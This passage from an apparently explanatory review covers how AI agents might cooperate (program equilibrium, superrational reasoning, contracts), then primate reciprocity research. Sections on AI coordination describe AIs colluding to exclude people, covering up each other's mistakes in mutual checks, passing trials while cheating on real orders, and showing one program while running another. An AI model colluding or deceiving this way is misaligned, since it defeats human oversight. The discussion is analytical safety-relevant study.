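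These gains shrink if dealing with a stranger takes much effort. In the first example, A saves 3 by trading, so it does better alone if finding B, describing the task and checking the result uses up more than that. Capable general-purpose models may also narrow the differences in skill. Differences in access will probably last longer, because the haulier's agent can look up which lorries are half empty and the wholesaler's agent can't. Sharing such a fact takes almost no effort, so c looks tiny and even a slim chance of a returned favour would justify it. But sharing can also weaken an agent's bargaining position, because a haulier that knows the wholesaler's orders for next month also knows how badly it needs lorries.

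### Reading each other's code

Software can do something no animal can, which is to show a partner the rule it will follow. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a one-off game in which each player submits a program and each program can read the other. The following program is enough for cooperation:

```
IF the other program's text is the same as mine
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
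```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both cooperate and each earns 2 (with b = 3 and c = 1). A player who submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, faces defection and earns at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". Cooperation holds in a single round, without reputation, because the code already specifies defection against any other program.

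Tennenholtz proved more generally that, with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which deal the players reach.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is no use between firms that write their programs independently, because it would defect against a program that states the same rule in different words. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need an identical opponent. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one reaches the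 ε case and cooperates. Each earlier simulation then copies that move, so the original programs cooperate too.

This works much like tit for tat. If an opponent cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent earns b[ε + (1 − ε)p] − cp. That rises with p as long as 1 − ε > c/b, so 1 − ε plays the same role as w, the chance of another round, in tit for tat. With b = 3 and c = 1, full cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is below two thirds. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method has a problem with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so at ε = 0.05 every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially.

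*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program. Two copies of it cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. Consider the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that when a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can prove the statement. So a proof that both programs cooperate exists, and the programs find it.

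Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this program into a population with seven others, using the same payoffs as above and letting successful programs spread. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. They then replaced the readable code with a signal that only partly identified the opponent, and made programs cooperate only if they were sufficiently confident of facing a suitable partner. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every simulated population reached full cooperation if it removed 48%. When programs required only 50% confidence, a signal that removed 14% was enough. The exact thresholds mean little, because a real market would contain far more than eight kinds of program,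 but the results suggest that programs may not need complete knowledge of each other to cooperate.

But the knowledge has to be of the right kind. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Testing a partner from the outside can fail for this reason. The wholesaler might send the haulier's agent a hundred trial requests and get a hundred honest answers, but the agent could still cheat on real orders if it can tell them from trials.

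In practice, programs have had difficulty analysing each other's code. In a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's source code, analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the opponent's code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are much better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they write programs which parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But these programs are short, whereas a modern agent's behaviour comes mostly from its network's weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. A network that took another network as input would also have to handle something at least as large as itself. The approach is more practical where agents hand a decision to a small program, such as a blockchain contract that other contracts can inspect.

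### Expecting the other to reason alike

Hofstadter (1985) argued that perfect reasoners should cooperate even if they meet once and can't see each other's choices. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone determines what to do in a social dilemma, everyone who reasons perfectly will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are that all cooperate or that all defect. The first is better, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do the same.

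Hofstadter tried this with twenty people, each of whom made one choice that applied to all nineteen others. Each person would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that defecting would be right even against one's own clone.

Smullyan's view fits causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes. The other player's decision is already made or is being made elsewhere, so defecting gains 1 whatever the other player chooses. In evidential decision theory, the choice also counts as evidence, so someone who chooses to cooperate learns that a clone is probably cooperating too. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Kundu and colleagues think the evidential view suits AI agents better than it suits people, since two agents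 may use the same module to decide. They cite Anthropic's tests of its own models, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

Kundu and colleagues' theory also covers partial resemblance. Let s be the probability that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. Under mutual defection, a player that switches to cooperation gives up c and gains b with probability s, so switching is worthwhile if sb > c. Under mutual cooperation, a player that switches to defection saves c and loses b with probability s, so switching is a mistake under the same condition. This is Hamilton's rule with s instead of r. With b = 3 and c = 1, any s above one third is enough, and cooperation can start even when everyone defects, which reciprocity in a well-mixed population cannot achieve. But only an agent that treats its own choice as evidence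 of the other's would accept this argument.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoided the philosophical dispute by asking what rule an owner should give its agent. Each agent sees only a number that measures how much the two agents' rules differ, and cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its owner chose. In their example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both owners choose 1, both agents always cooperate and each owner earns 2 (again with b = 3 and c = 1). Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. Its agent cooperates half the time, but the gap of 0.25 makes the other agent cooperate only three quarters of the time. The owner who lowered the threshold earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, instead of 2.

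Neural networks did not find such rules unaided. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained two randomly initialised networks against each other in a more complex version of the game, the networks generally settled on mutual defection. After preliminary training to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The networks therefore needed this preliminary training, though each owner could provide it separately. The agents also needed a trustworthy measure of how similar they were, and a partner has an incentive to exaggerate the similarity.

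This reasoning is easiest to apply when both players face the same choice. "Do what I would do" is ambiguous when one player is a haulier deciding whether to mention a bridge and the other is a wholesaler deciding whether to share a forecast. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to games in which the players' positions differ. But it requires players to be transparent to each other in every possible world, including those in which they chose differently, and separately built systems are unlikely to come close to that level of transparency.

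### Contracts and mediators

A contract needs neither readable code nor similar reasoning. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how each party's commitment to honour a contract depends on the other's. This resembles Tennenholtz's program, except that a court enforces the contract. Suppose each agent leaves a deposit of 2 with a mediator, who keeps it if the agent defects. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns −2, while cooperating earns −1. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases. The deposit only has to exceed c, the amount a defector saves, however large b is.

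Two agents could agree on such a deposit without any instruction from their owners, but somebody has to judge whether each kept its word. This is easy when an agent promised to deliver something, but hard when it promised to pass on anything useful. The same device helps parties collude. If every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, undercutting wins no customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that the monopoly price then becomes each seller's best choice, whatever the others do. Researchers have also tested contracts, mediators and similarity signals on language models.

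### Whether AI systems will coordinate better than people

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, thinks that AI systems will probably be able to coordinate far more easily than people can. His main example is a merger between two AIs that each have a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how well they serve the AI's goals. The two could jointly build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their formulas, check that it does so, and hand over everything they control. Only one agent would remain, so there would be no agreement to enforce. People come closest to this when they form companies, but companies still spend a lot on catching shirkers and containing office politics.

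The economist Robin Hanson found the claim that AI would be vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face". He mainly objected that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. The two driving models that failed to clear a path for an ambulance are a small example, since they had the same goal but different habits. Dai replied that most real coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. Dai also argued that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage. But competition favours good coordinators only if they can keep defectors out, which weakens this second argument.

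Much of the disagreement is about how well merging describes real systems. Today's networks have no utility function that anyone can read out. One critic compared AIs reading each other's weights to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Defenders of merging answer that AIs could merge without an explicit utility function, by adding together the scores that their two networks give to each option or by negotiating over the training of a new system. Both methods still require each side to know that the output of the other's network reflects its real preferences.

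Verification is hard even when code is readable. An AI can show a partner one program and run another, or choose what to show based on what will persuade the partner. It may also be harder to punish than a person, who has only one body. But a program can run in a sealed environment while a third party watches, which no human negotiator can offer. Better tools for inspecting networks would strengthen Dai's case more than greater intelligence would, because a more intelligent partner is also better at lying.

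Even with perfect verification, the two systems must still agree on how to divide the gains. In the exchange between A and B, trading saves 6 in total, and an even split gives each 3. But B is better off with any positive share, so A could demand 5 and threaten to walk away. If B does the same, they may fail to agree and save nothing. Merging doesn't remove this problem, because they would have to bargain over the weights instead.

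Knowing the likely result of a fight isn't enough to prevent it either, if neither side can enforce a deal. Suppose country A would beat country B with probability 0.9, with great losses on both sides. They could avoid the war by drawing lots with the same odds. But if A lost the draw, it could attack anyway. That option would raise B's overall chance of being conquered to 0.99, so B would refuse to draw. Easy enforcement would remove this obstacle, and this is the strongest part of Dai's case.

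### A bloc, or checks and balances

Some people hope that many AIs with different goals will keep each other in check. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, made this case in its book *Gaming the Future*, which takes the separation of powers in the US Constitution as a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, instead expects that sufficiently capable AIs would reach agreements with each other and leave people out, so that from the outside they would act as a single power.

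Those who share this worry often cite colonial history. European states fought each other constantly and still divided most of Africa between them, and Spanish conquistadors overthrew empires while feuding among themselves. These cases suggest that rivals can dominate outsiders without coordinating well. If so, the dispute between Dai and Hanson matters less for human safety than it seems. But the colonial powers answered to nobody in the places they took, whereas today's AI agents run on computers that people own and can switch off.

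When two AI systems inspect each other's work, how well the checks work depends partly on the same quantities as cooperation does. If one system covers up the other's mistake, it forgoes a reward of 1 for reporting and saves the other a penalty of 3. This is the donation game, with the cover-up as the helpful act. Repeated dealings can sustain it if w, the chance that the two meet again, exceeds one third. If the people in charge raise the reward to 2.5, w has to exceed 0.83, and they can lower w by rarely pairing the same two systems. Lowering w doesn't help against systems that cooperate because they reason alike, so the inspector should also run on a different model. These rewards work only while people can tell a true report from a false one.

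The engineer Eric Drexler argues that operators can easily prevent collusion, and that many specialised systems with limited goals could remain tools. Such precautions are probably practical, but a developer in a hurry may skip them, much as developers skip computer security.

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked what competition among trillions of AIs would select for. He argued against the common fear that it would eliminate every value except the drive to acquire resources. Human kindness and anger at cheats, he said, evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals that don't. AIs could cooperate even more deeply, since they could exchange internal states directly, remember every past dealing and perhaps inspect each other for deceit.

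This argument gives more reason to doubt that AIs must be ruthless than to expect them to be kind to people. Millidge lists conditions for such values to evolve, including repeated dealings, gains from trade and roughly equal power. An AI that can work out exactly when defection is safe has less use for a general habit of decency. People may also not meet the condition of equal power. Selection among AIs would favour fair dealing with partners that can return a favour or punish a betrayal, and a person who thinks and replies thousands of times more slowly than an AI may be unable to do either. Millidge tentatively proposes connecting people more closely to AI systems and making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that those AIs have reason to band together against any that don't.

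## Evidence from primates: group living, exchange and signals

Monkeys and apes meet most of the conditions for reciprocity. Many live for decades, recognise one another and deal with the same companions every day, and nobody designed them to help each other. But most of the evidence comes from animals of the same species, often in the same group, which are more like variants of one AI model than like separately built agents, such as a haulier's and a wholesaler's. A few studies of separate groups, and of different species that travel together, offer a closer comparison.

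### Inferring how extinct primates lived

Social behaviour doesn't fossilise, so biologists infer how extinct primates lived from the behaviour of their living descendants. They start with a family tree based on DNA, using fossils to date some of the branching points, and record whether each living species lives alone, in pairs or in groups. They assume every lineage has some chance per million years of switching from one way of life to another. A computer searches for the switching rates that best explain how the living species live, and calculates how probable each way of life was for each ancestor.

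Suppose two sister species both live in pairs, and each has had a 10% chance of switching between solitary and pair living since they separated. If their common ancestor lived in pairs, the chance that both still do is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the ancestor lived alone, both must have switched, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Finding both species in pairs is therefore 81 times as probable if the ancestor lived in pairs. For a much older ancestor, the chance of switching might be 40%, and the ratio drops to 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. Conclusions about the earliest primates are therefore less certain than those about recent ones, and mistakes in classifying a few living species can change them.

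### Loners, pairs and groups

Shultz, Opie and Atkinson (2011) used this method to argue that primates went straight from foraging alone to living in large, loose groups of males and females, about 52 million years ago. Pairs, and harems of one male with several females, developed out of such groups only about 16 million years ago. The move into groups coincided with a switch from night-time to daytime activity. An animal that feeds at night can avoid notice by staying alone and quiet, but by day predators can see it, so it is probably safer in company. Stable bonds came later, and Shultz and colleagues think these bonds made it easier for alliances and joint defence of food to evolve.

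Kappeler and Pozzi (2019), in *Evolutionary transitions toward pair living in nonhuman primates*, used a larger sample of 362 species and inferred a different history. In their best-fitting model, solitary lineages never move directly to group living. They first move to living in pairs, and groups with several males and females evolve from pairs. On average across 10,000 simulated histories, lineages moved from solitary life to pairs about ten times and from pairs to such groups about nine times. Reverse moves were less common.

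The behaviour of living species was more than a hundred billion times as probable under this model as under the one Shultz and colleagues proposed. But that figure depends on every species being in the right category, and researchers disagree about the categories. An earlier study of 361 primate species classed 29% as pair-living, while Shultz and colleagues classed only 19% of a smaller sample that way. Kappeler and Pozzi kept their own classification but reran their analysis on only the species Shultz and colleagues had used, and pairs still came first. They concluded that the dispute was mostly about how to classify species and less about sample size.

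Olivier, Martin and colleagues, in *Primate social organization evolved from a flexible pair-living ancestor* (2024), tried to improve the classification. They used only field observations, which covered 498 populations of 223 species, according to CNRS's *Ancestors of primates lived in pairs*. They counted how many social units in each population were lone animals, pairs or groups, rather than giving each species a single label. More than half of the species had more than one social arrangement, according to the University of Zurich's *Early Primates Likely Lived in Pairs*. Many nocturnal lemurs and their relatives, which biologists had long thought were solitary, live in pairs.

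From these data, Olivier and colleagues inferred that the ancestor of all primates, some 70 million years ago, lived mostly in pairs, with solitary animals making up 10 to 20% of its social units. Part of the argument relies on fossils showing that early primates were small and lived in trees, like many pair-living species today. A "pair" here is a male and a female that share a range and a sleeping place. They may have kept each other warm and driven off competitors, but they did not necessarily mate only with each other or raise their young together.

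Kappeler and Pozzi put the probability that the first primates were solitary at only about two thirds. Like Olivier and colleagues, they think larger groups came after pairs. According to *Tolerant mothers*, a 2024 paper on a solitary African rodent, researchers have recently inferred that even-toed hoofed mammals, and possibly marsupials, also had pair-living ancestors. If so, biologists have to explain why some species began living alone, which they used to assume was the ancestral state.

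If pairs came first, kinship probably had a larger role in the origin of primate cooperation. Shultz and colleagues propose that animals, not necessarily related, gathered for safety and later began to cooperate. In Kappeler and Pozzi's account, a pair becomes a group when another adult joins, most often a second female. She may be a grown daughter who has not left. Even if she isn't, the two females are likely to be close relatives, because daughters tend to settle near their mothers. Kin selection could then favour help between them from the start.

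The first history is the more encouraging precedent for separately built AI systems because it starts with strangers who gain from being in the same place. The second is closer to what one would expect from copies of one model. The original pair is a partial exception, since the male and female usually come from different families. But their offspring give them a shared stake in the future, which two firms' agents lack unless their owners create one.

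### Grooming and support in fights

Primates spend much of their time grooming, which means picking dirt and parasites out of a companion's fur. They also take sides in each other's fights, which is riskier. If monkeys return favours, a monkey that has just been groomed should be more willing to support the groomer in a fight.

In 1984, Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney tested whether grooming makes wild vervet monkeys more willing to support the groomer in a fight. After one monkey had groomed another, they played the groomer's call for help to the groomed monkey from a hidden loudspeaker. For comparison, they played such calls when the two had not recently groomed. There was no real fight to join, so they measured how long the listener looked towards the speaker. Unrelated monkeys looked on average 4.41 seconds longer after grooming, in nine or ten trials per condition, according to *No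 evidence that grooming is exchanged for coalitionary support* (O'Hearn, Ruiz-Lambides and colleagues, 2022). Among close relatives, recent grooming made no clear difference, which suggests that relatives pay attention to each other's calls anyway.

*Extent and limits of cooperation in animals* (Cheney, 2011) describes a later experiment on wild baboons that found much the same pattern. Females heard a recording of a lower-ranking female's call for help at least ten minutes after grooming with her or threatening her. After grooming, they moved towards the loudspeaker and approached their former partner, but only if the two were not close relatives. Grooming without the call did not have this effect, so the baboons were not simply looking for more grooming.

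O'Hearn and colleagues tried the experiment on rhesus macaques living freely on an island off Puerto Rico, in 64 trials with 39 females. Some listeners heard the call of a female who had groomed them in the past hour, and others heard the call of a female who had groomed them often over two years. Neither group responded more strongly than females who had not had recent contact with anyone. After being groomed, females were slower to look towards their groomer's call than towards another female's, and looked for less time. The samples were small, but an effect as large as the one in vervets would probably have shown up.

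One possible reason for the difference is that O'Hearn and colleagues knew who the monkeys' fathers were. Seyfarth and Cheney did not, so some of their "unrelated" vervets may have been relatives on the father's side. The species also differ, and rhesus society has an especially strict hierarchy. Support is also rare among rhesus monkeys. Only 13 of the 125 bouts of screaming that O'Hearn and colleagues recorded in real fights brought in an ally.

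Studies that combine results from many groups find a link between favours given and received. Gabriele Schino combined data from 14 primate species and found that monkeys and apes tend to support those who groom them, but the correlation was weak. Schino and Filippo Aureli (2008) then studied grooming alone in 48 groups from 22 species and found that females preferred to groom the companions that groomed them most. Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven (2013) tested whether food sharing was reciprocal in 32 populations of humans and other primates. After allowing for kinship and for begging or harassment, they found correlations between 0.20 and 0.48, depending on how strictly they controlled for other explanations. These correlations mean that reciprocity accounted for between 4% and 23% of the variation. Kinship and begging or harassment had effects of similar size.

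Jaeggi and Gurven found reciprocity of similar strength in humans and other primates. But UC Santa Barbara, where both researchers worked, reported that only humans showed evidence of reciprocity in food sharing. This probably means that other primates do not repay food with food, though they may repay it with grooming or support. They also rarely hand food over. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, puts active giving at 1 to 4% of food sharing in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Usually the owner lets another animal take some.

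Monkeys also respond to scarcity, as the theory of biological markets predicts. In an experiment that Cheney describes, researchers set up a food container that only one low-ranking vervet female could open. Other monkeys began to groom her more. When the researchers let a second female open the container too, the extra grooming that the first received shrank. The monkeys adjusted how much they groomed to the number of suppliers, without needing a long history with either female.

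### Chimpanzees in the laboratory

Results from experiments with captive chimpanzees are less consistent. In 2005, Joan Silk and colleagues let 18 chimpanzees choose between two options that gave the chooser the same food, one of which also delivered food to a familiar but unrelated chimpanzee in another enclosure. In terms of the donation game, b was positive and c was zero, so even a slight concern for the other animal should have been enough to favor the option that fed both. The chimpanzees were no more likely to choose the option that delivered food to both enclosures when a partner was present than when the other enclosure was empty.

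Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011) got a different result when they had seven female chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. The females favoured the colour that brought food for both themselves and a partner over the one that brought food only for themselves. Cheney notes that chimpanzees also help a partner get food in some other experiments, especially when the partner is reaching for it or asking. One explanation for the mixed results is that a chimpanzee concentrating on its own food may not notice what happens to its partner. Silk and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that chimpanzees don't reliably help when they lose nothing by helping, but weaker evidence that they don't care whether others get food.

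Chimpanzees are better at choosing useful partners. Alicia Melis and colleagues (2006) put food on a tray that moved only if both ends of a rope were pulled at once. A chimpanzee could unlock a door to let in a partner, and did so mostly when the ends were too far apart for one animal to reach both. Given a choice between a skilled partner and a clumsy one, the chimpanzees chose them about equally at first but learned to prefer the skilled one.

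Short-term repayment of help in apes looks possible but fragile. When Melis and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between a partner that had helped them and one that had not, the chimpanzees favoured the helper only slightly and did not consistently avoid the other. Sarah Brosnan's team found no sign that chimpanzees gave more food to partners that had fed them. However, *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (2023) reported that apes repay both good and bad treatment.

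Primates might fail to punish cheats because they don't recognize cheating. In one experiment, a chimpanzee watched food go into two buckets, while a rival saw only one filled. If the rival chose first, the chimpanzee then tended to pick the bucket that the rival had not seen being filled, apparently taking account of what the rival knew. But when experimenters misled the rival about where the food was, chimpanzees did not seem to take the false belief into account. Cheney suggested that an animal with this limitation could not tell a partner that deceives it from one that is unable to help. In 2016, however, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked apes' eye movements and found that they looked in advance to where a mistaken person would search, which weakens Cheney's explanation.

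### Keeping score or keeping friends

Biologists disagree sharply about how to interpret this evidence. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, reported that most reviews considered reciprocity absent or very rare outside humans, and that other researchers had disputed every claimed case. Yet *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* cites evidence of reciprocal exchange in more than 160 species. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as reciprocity. There are few good examples of a particular favour causing a particular repayment, but many of animals giving the most help, over months or years, to those who help them most.

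The first kind, score-keeping, can exist in animals with small brains. In one experiment, pied flycatchers chose which of two neighbours to help drive off an owl. They mostly helped the neighbour that had recently helped them do the same, rather than the one the experimenters had kept from helping. Trained rats and capuchin monkeys have also favoured partners that had fed them. So the weak results from chimpanzees probably don't show that score-keeping is too difficult for a primate.

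Cheney thinks primates often don't bother to keep track of favors, because they mostly deal with long-term partners. A single bout of grooming is often one-sided, but the strongest bonds are between animals whose grooming balances out over a long period. Among captive Japanese macaques, relatives never supported each other in the half hour after grooming, even when they had the chance. Male chimpanzees exchange grooming, meat and support in fights. These exchanges also even out over time, and kinship and time spent together do not fully explain the balance.

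Schino and Aureli proposed that animals reciprocate favours through "emotional bookkeeping". Each favour makes an animal feel slightly better about the companion that did it, and that feeling influences how the animal treats the companion later. The animal doesn't have to remember each favour or predict what it will get back.

This could account for the playback results. Suppose that an animal's attitude to each companion is a score between 0 and 1, and that each favour moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 and each refusal a tenth of the way towards 0. If an acquaintance at 0.1 grooms the animal once, the score rises to 0.19, nearly double. If a close friend at 0.9 does the same, it rises only to 0.91. Recent grooming would then matter a good deal between acquaintances and hardly at all between friends or relatives. If the close friend fails to help, the score falls only to 0.81 and cooperation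 can continue, whereas two tit-for-tat players would start retaliating.

The same system allows freeloading. Some male chimpanzees seldom join border patrols, which are dangerous if they meet a larger party. These males still share in the benefits of the territory, and nobody seems to punish them. Some lionesses regularly hang back when intruders approach. The ones in front look round at them but don't avoid or attack them afterwards. These freeloaders may be relatives, or may contribute in other ways, such as hunting. Cheney also notes that people rarely keep a strict count of favours with friends, and tend to do so more with those they deal with less often.

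Schino and Aureli, in *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, distinguish two ways an animal can protect itself from poor partners. In partner control, it changes how it treats a particular partner, as in tit for tat. Surbeck and Hohmann (2015), who studied exchanges among unrelated bonobos, describe partner-control models as ways to limit exploitation within a pair. In partner choice, the animal spends more time with better partners. Group-living primates always have other companions available, so partner choice may provide much of the protection that models attribute to retaliation.

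The lasting-bond account suggests that a haulier's AI agent and a wholesaler's could stay on good terms without agreeing how many forecasts equal one warning about a bridge, if each keeps a rough running score of the other. But that score takes many encounters to develop, so it is of little help to agents that meet only a few times.

### Cooperation across groups and species

Most of the animals discussed so far grew up together, but golden snub-nosed monkeys in China may be a case of separate units joining. In *Satellite telemetry and social modeling offer new insights*, Qi, Garber and colleagues (2014) tracked a society in which several families, each with one male and several females, form a breeding band. The band and the groups of males that travel with it make up a herd. Herds meet in some seasons and exchange members. Qi and colleagues concluded that this system grew out of independent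 families that came together.

Similar societies can also form by division. In hamadryas baboons and geladas, large mixed groups probably split into one-male units that stayed in contact, according to *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans*. The two kinds of society look much alike today, so an observer could not tell from the present arrangement alone whether the units had once been strangers.

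Bonobos provide more direct evidence of individuals helping outsiders. Chimpanzees are usually hostile to neighbouring groups, but neighbouring bonobo groups often meet peacefully and may stay together for days. For two years, Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) followed 31 adults in two groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's Kokolopori reserve. The groups remained distinct, but when they met, some bonobos groomed members of the other group, shared food with them or formed alliances with them, often with no immediate return. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group were also the most likely to cooperate outside it, and they tended to do so with outsiders that were cooperative too.

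This kind of sorting can support help between non-relatives, as it does in the models. Bonobos do this without a shared authority or an agreement between the groups. But it isn't clear that they judge how cooperative an outsider is, because sociable animals from both groups may just end up near each other. The study also covers only two groups of one species, with the same signals and much the same habits. The groups are about as separate as copies of one AI model run by different owners.

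In Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, red colobus monkeys often travel with another species, Diana monkeys. Ronald Noë, who helped develop the theory of biological markets, and Redouan Bshary suspected that the colobus were seeking protection from chimpanzees, which hunt them far more often than they hunt Dianas. In 1997 they reported that the two species spent most time together during the chimpanzees' hunting season, because the colobus changed their behaviour.

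Noë and Bshary then played recordings of chimpanzees from hidden speakers. Lone colobus groups joined Diana monkeys, and existing mixed groups stayed together longer. Recordings of leopards, another predator, had neither effect. Diana monkeys are useful company because they are good at spotting danger coming from the ground. Bshary and Noë argued that the Dianas gain some protection too, though it was the colobus that adjusted their movements to the hunting season.

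Diana monkeys in the same forest also understand another species' warnings. Male Campbell's monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards and crowned eagles. In 2000, Klaus Zuberbühler played these calls to Diana monkeys, who answered with their own alarm call for the same predator. To test whether they were responding to the meaning or just the sound, he played a Campbell's alarm call, waited five minutes and then played the sound of a predator. After an eagle alarm, the Dianas reacted little to an eagle's shriek, as though they already knew about the eagle, but they called vigorously when they heard a leopard's growl.

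Diana monkeys also pick up finer distinctions in Campbell's monkeys' calls. A male Campbell's monkey sometimes gives a pair of low "booms" before his alarm calls when the danger is less immediate. Zuberbühler (2002) found that Dianas mostly ignored Campbell's alarms that began with booms. When he played the same booms before Diana alarm calls, the Dianas responded as usual. They seem to have learned a rule that applies only to Campbell's calls.

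Alarm calling between monkey species is probably the closest natural parallel to two systems from different makers exchanging information. The species' alarm calls have no common design, although Campbell's and Diana monkeys are fairly close relatives and may have inherited similar ways of listening. But the exchange isn't necessarily a trade, because calling warns the caller's relatives and can also benefit the caller directly. Leopards rely on surprise and tend to leave once monkeys have spotted them. The monkeys usually go quiet when they detect chimpanzees, which can chase them through the trees and could use the noise to find them.

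The Dianas may therefore be eavesdropping on calls that would happen anyway, much as a purchasing agent might read a timetable that a haulier posts for its own customers. The playbacks don't test whether the calls evolved partly because they help the other species, which the narrow definition of cooperation requires. They do show that useful information can pass between species without trust or reciprocity, as long as the sender has its own reason to signal and the listener has enough experience to interpret it.

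### Whether talk took over from grooming

Grooming maintains bonds, but it takes time. Dunbar, in *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates*, argues that living in a group is difficult more for social reasons than because of competition for food. Animals drift apart because some want to rest while others are still feeding, and crowding causes stress that lowers female fertility. In mammals with simple societies, this limits groups to about five adult females. Baboon females are most fertile in groups of about 16 adult females, or about 50 animals in total.

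Dunbar thinks that primates reached these larger group sizes by forming coalitions that protect their members from harassment. Slow stroking of the skin during grooming releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers, and this helps the two animals bond. But a monkey can usually groom only one companion at a time, and it also has to eat, travel and rest.

In 1993, Dunbar proposed that talking let human ancestors bond in larger groups than grooming allowed. Primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, and Dunbar extrapolated from this to a natural human group of about 150. To bond a group of that size by grooming, people would need to spend about 40% of their day on it, roughly twice as much as any other primate does. A speaker can address about three listeners at once, can talk while walking or working, and can pass on news about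 people who aren't there. Dunbar suggested that vocal exchanges first supplemented grooming and later developed into language.

Some studies of living primates fit the first part of this account. Karen McComb and Stuart Semple (2005) found that species with more kinds of call tend to live in larger groups and spend more time grooming. Ipek Kulahci and colleagues (2015) found that ring-tailed lemurs respond selectively to the calls of companions they often groom with. Calls may help these partners stay in contact when they are too far apart to groom. But in both studies calling accompanies grooming, and neither shows that calls can replace it.

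Critics have questioned the numbers. Cyril Grueter and colleagues (2013) found that living on the ground predicted a species' grooming time better than group size did, perhaps because ground-living animals pick up more dirt and parasites. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues (2021) re-estimated human group size from brain size, using newer data and methods. One of their analyses gave a 95% interval of 4 to 520 people, too wide to support any particular figure. Without a reliable group size, the argument that people would have run out of time for grooming is much weaker.

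The anthropologist Camilla Power raised a different objection. Grooming shows commitment because an animal that spends half an hour on one companion can't spend it on another. Words take hardly any effort, so a listener has less reason to believe that a friendly speaker will help when it matters. Language could have replaced grooming as a way to bond only if people had some other way to tell who was reliable. AI agents face the same problem, since a program can send friendly messages to a thousand partners at once.

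### Causes, ancestors and hidden relatives

Reconstructions of primate history can show that traits changed together, but not which caused the other. Primates may have formed groups because daytime activity exposed them to predators, or they may have become active by day because living in groups made it safer. Olivier and colleagues found that body size also has a large effect. Larger animals may find it harder to hide but be at less risk from predators.

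There are also fewer independent cases than species. Kappeler and Pozzi had data on 362 species but inferred only about ten transitions from solitary life to pairs. Baboons and macaques live in many kinds of habitat, yet nearly all of them live in groups, probably because their common ancestor did. Counting each species as a separate test of why groups form would therefore overstate the evidence. The statistical methods allow for shared ancestry, but the small number of independent origins still limits what they can show.

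Researchers can mistake help between relatives for reciprocity if they don't know the animals are related. Field biologists can usually see who an animal's mother is, but they need genetic tests to identify its father. If one male fathers many of a group's young in the same year, females of the same age may be half-sisters, unknown to researchers. Their relatedness is one quarter, so kin selection can favour help between them when the benefit is more than four times what the helper gives up. O'Hearn and colleagues could rule out this mistake because their island colony has genetic records for more than 4,500 animals, which few field sites can match.

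The two explanations can also both be true. Carter, Schino and Farine point out that an animal may consider both kinship and past help when deciding whom to help. Relatives spend more time together and so have more chances to exchange favours, which means a correlation between help given and help received could come from either kinship or exchange.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by controlling which animals get to help, as the flycatcher researchers did when they kept one neighbour away. This is much harder with wild primates, because experimenters can't make one baboon groom another. The playback researchers had to wait for grooming to happen, and two females that groomed that morning may already have been on better terms for some other reason.

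## Computer simulations and learning agents

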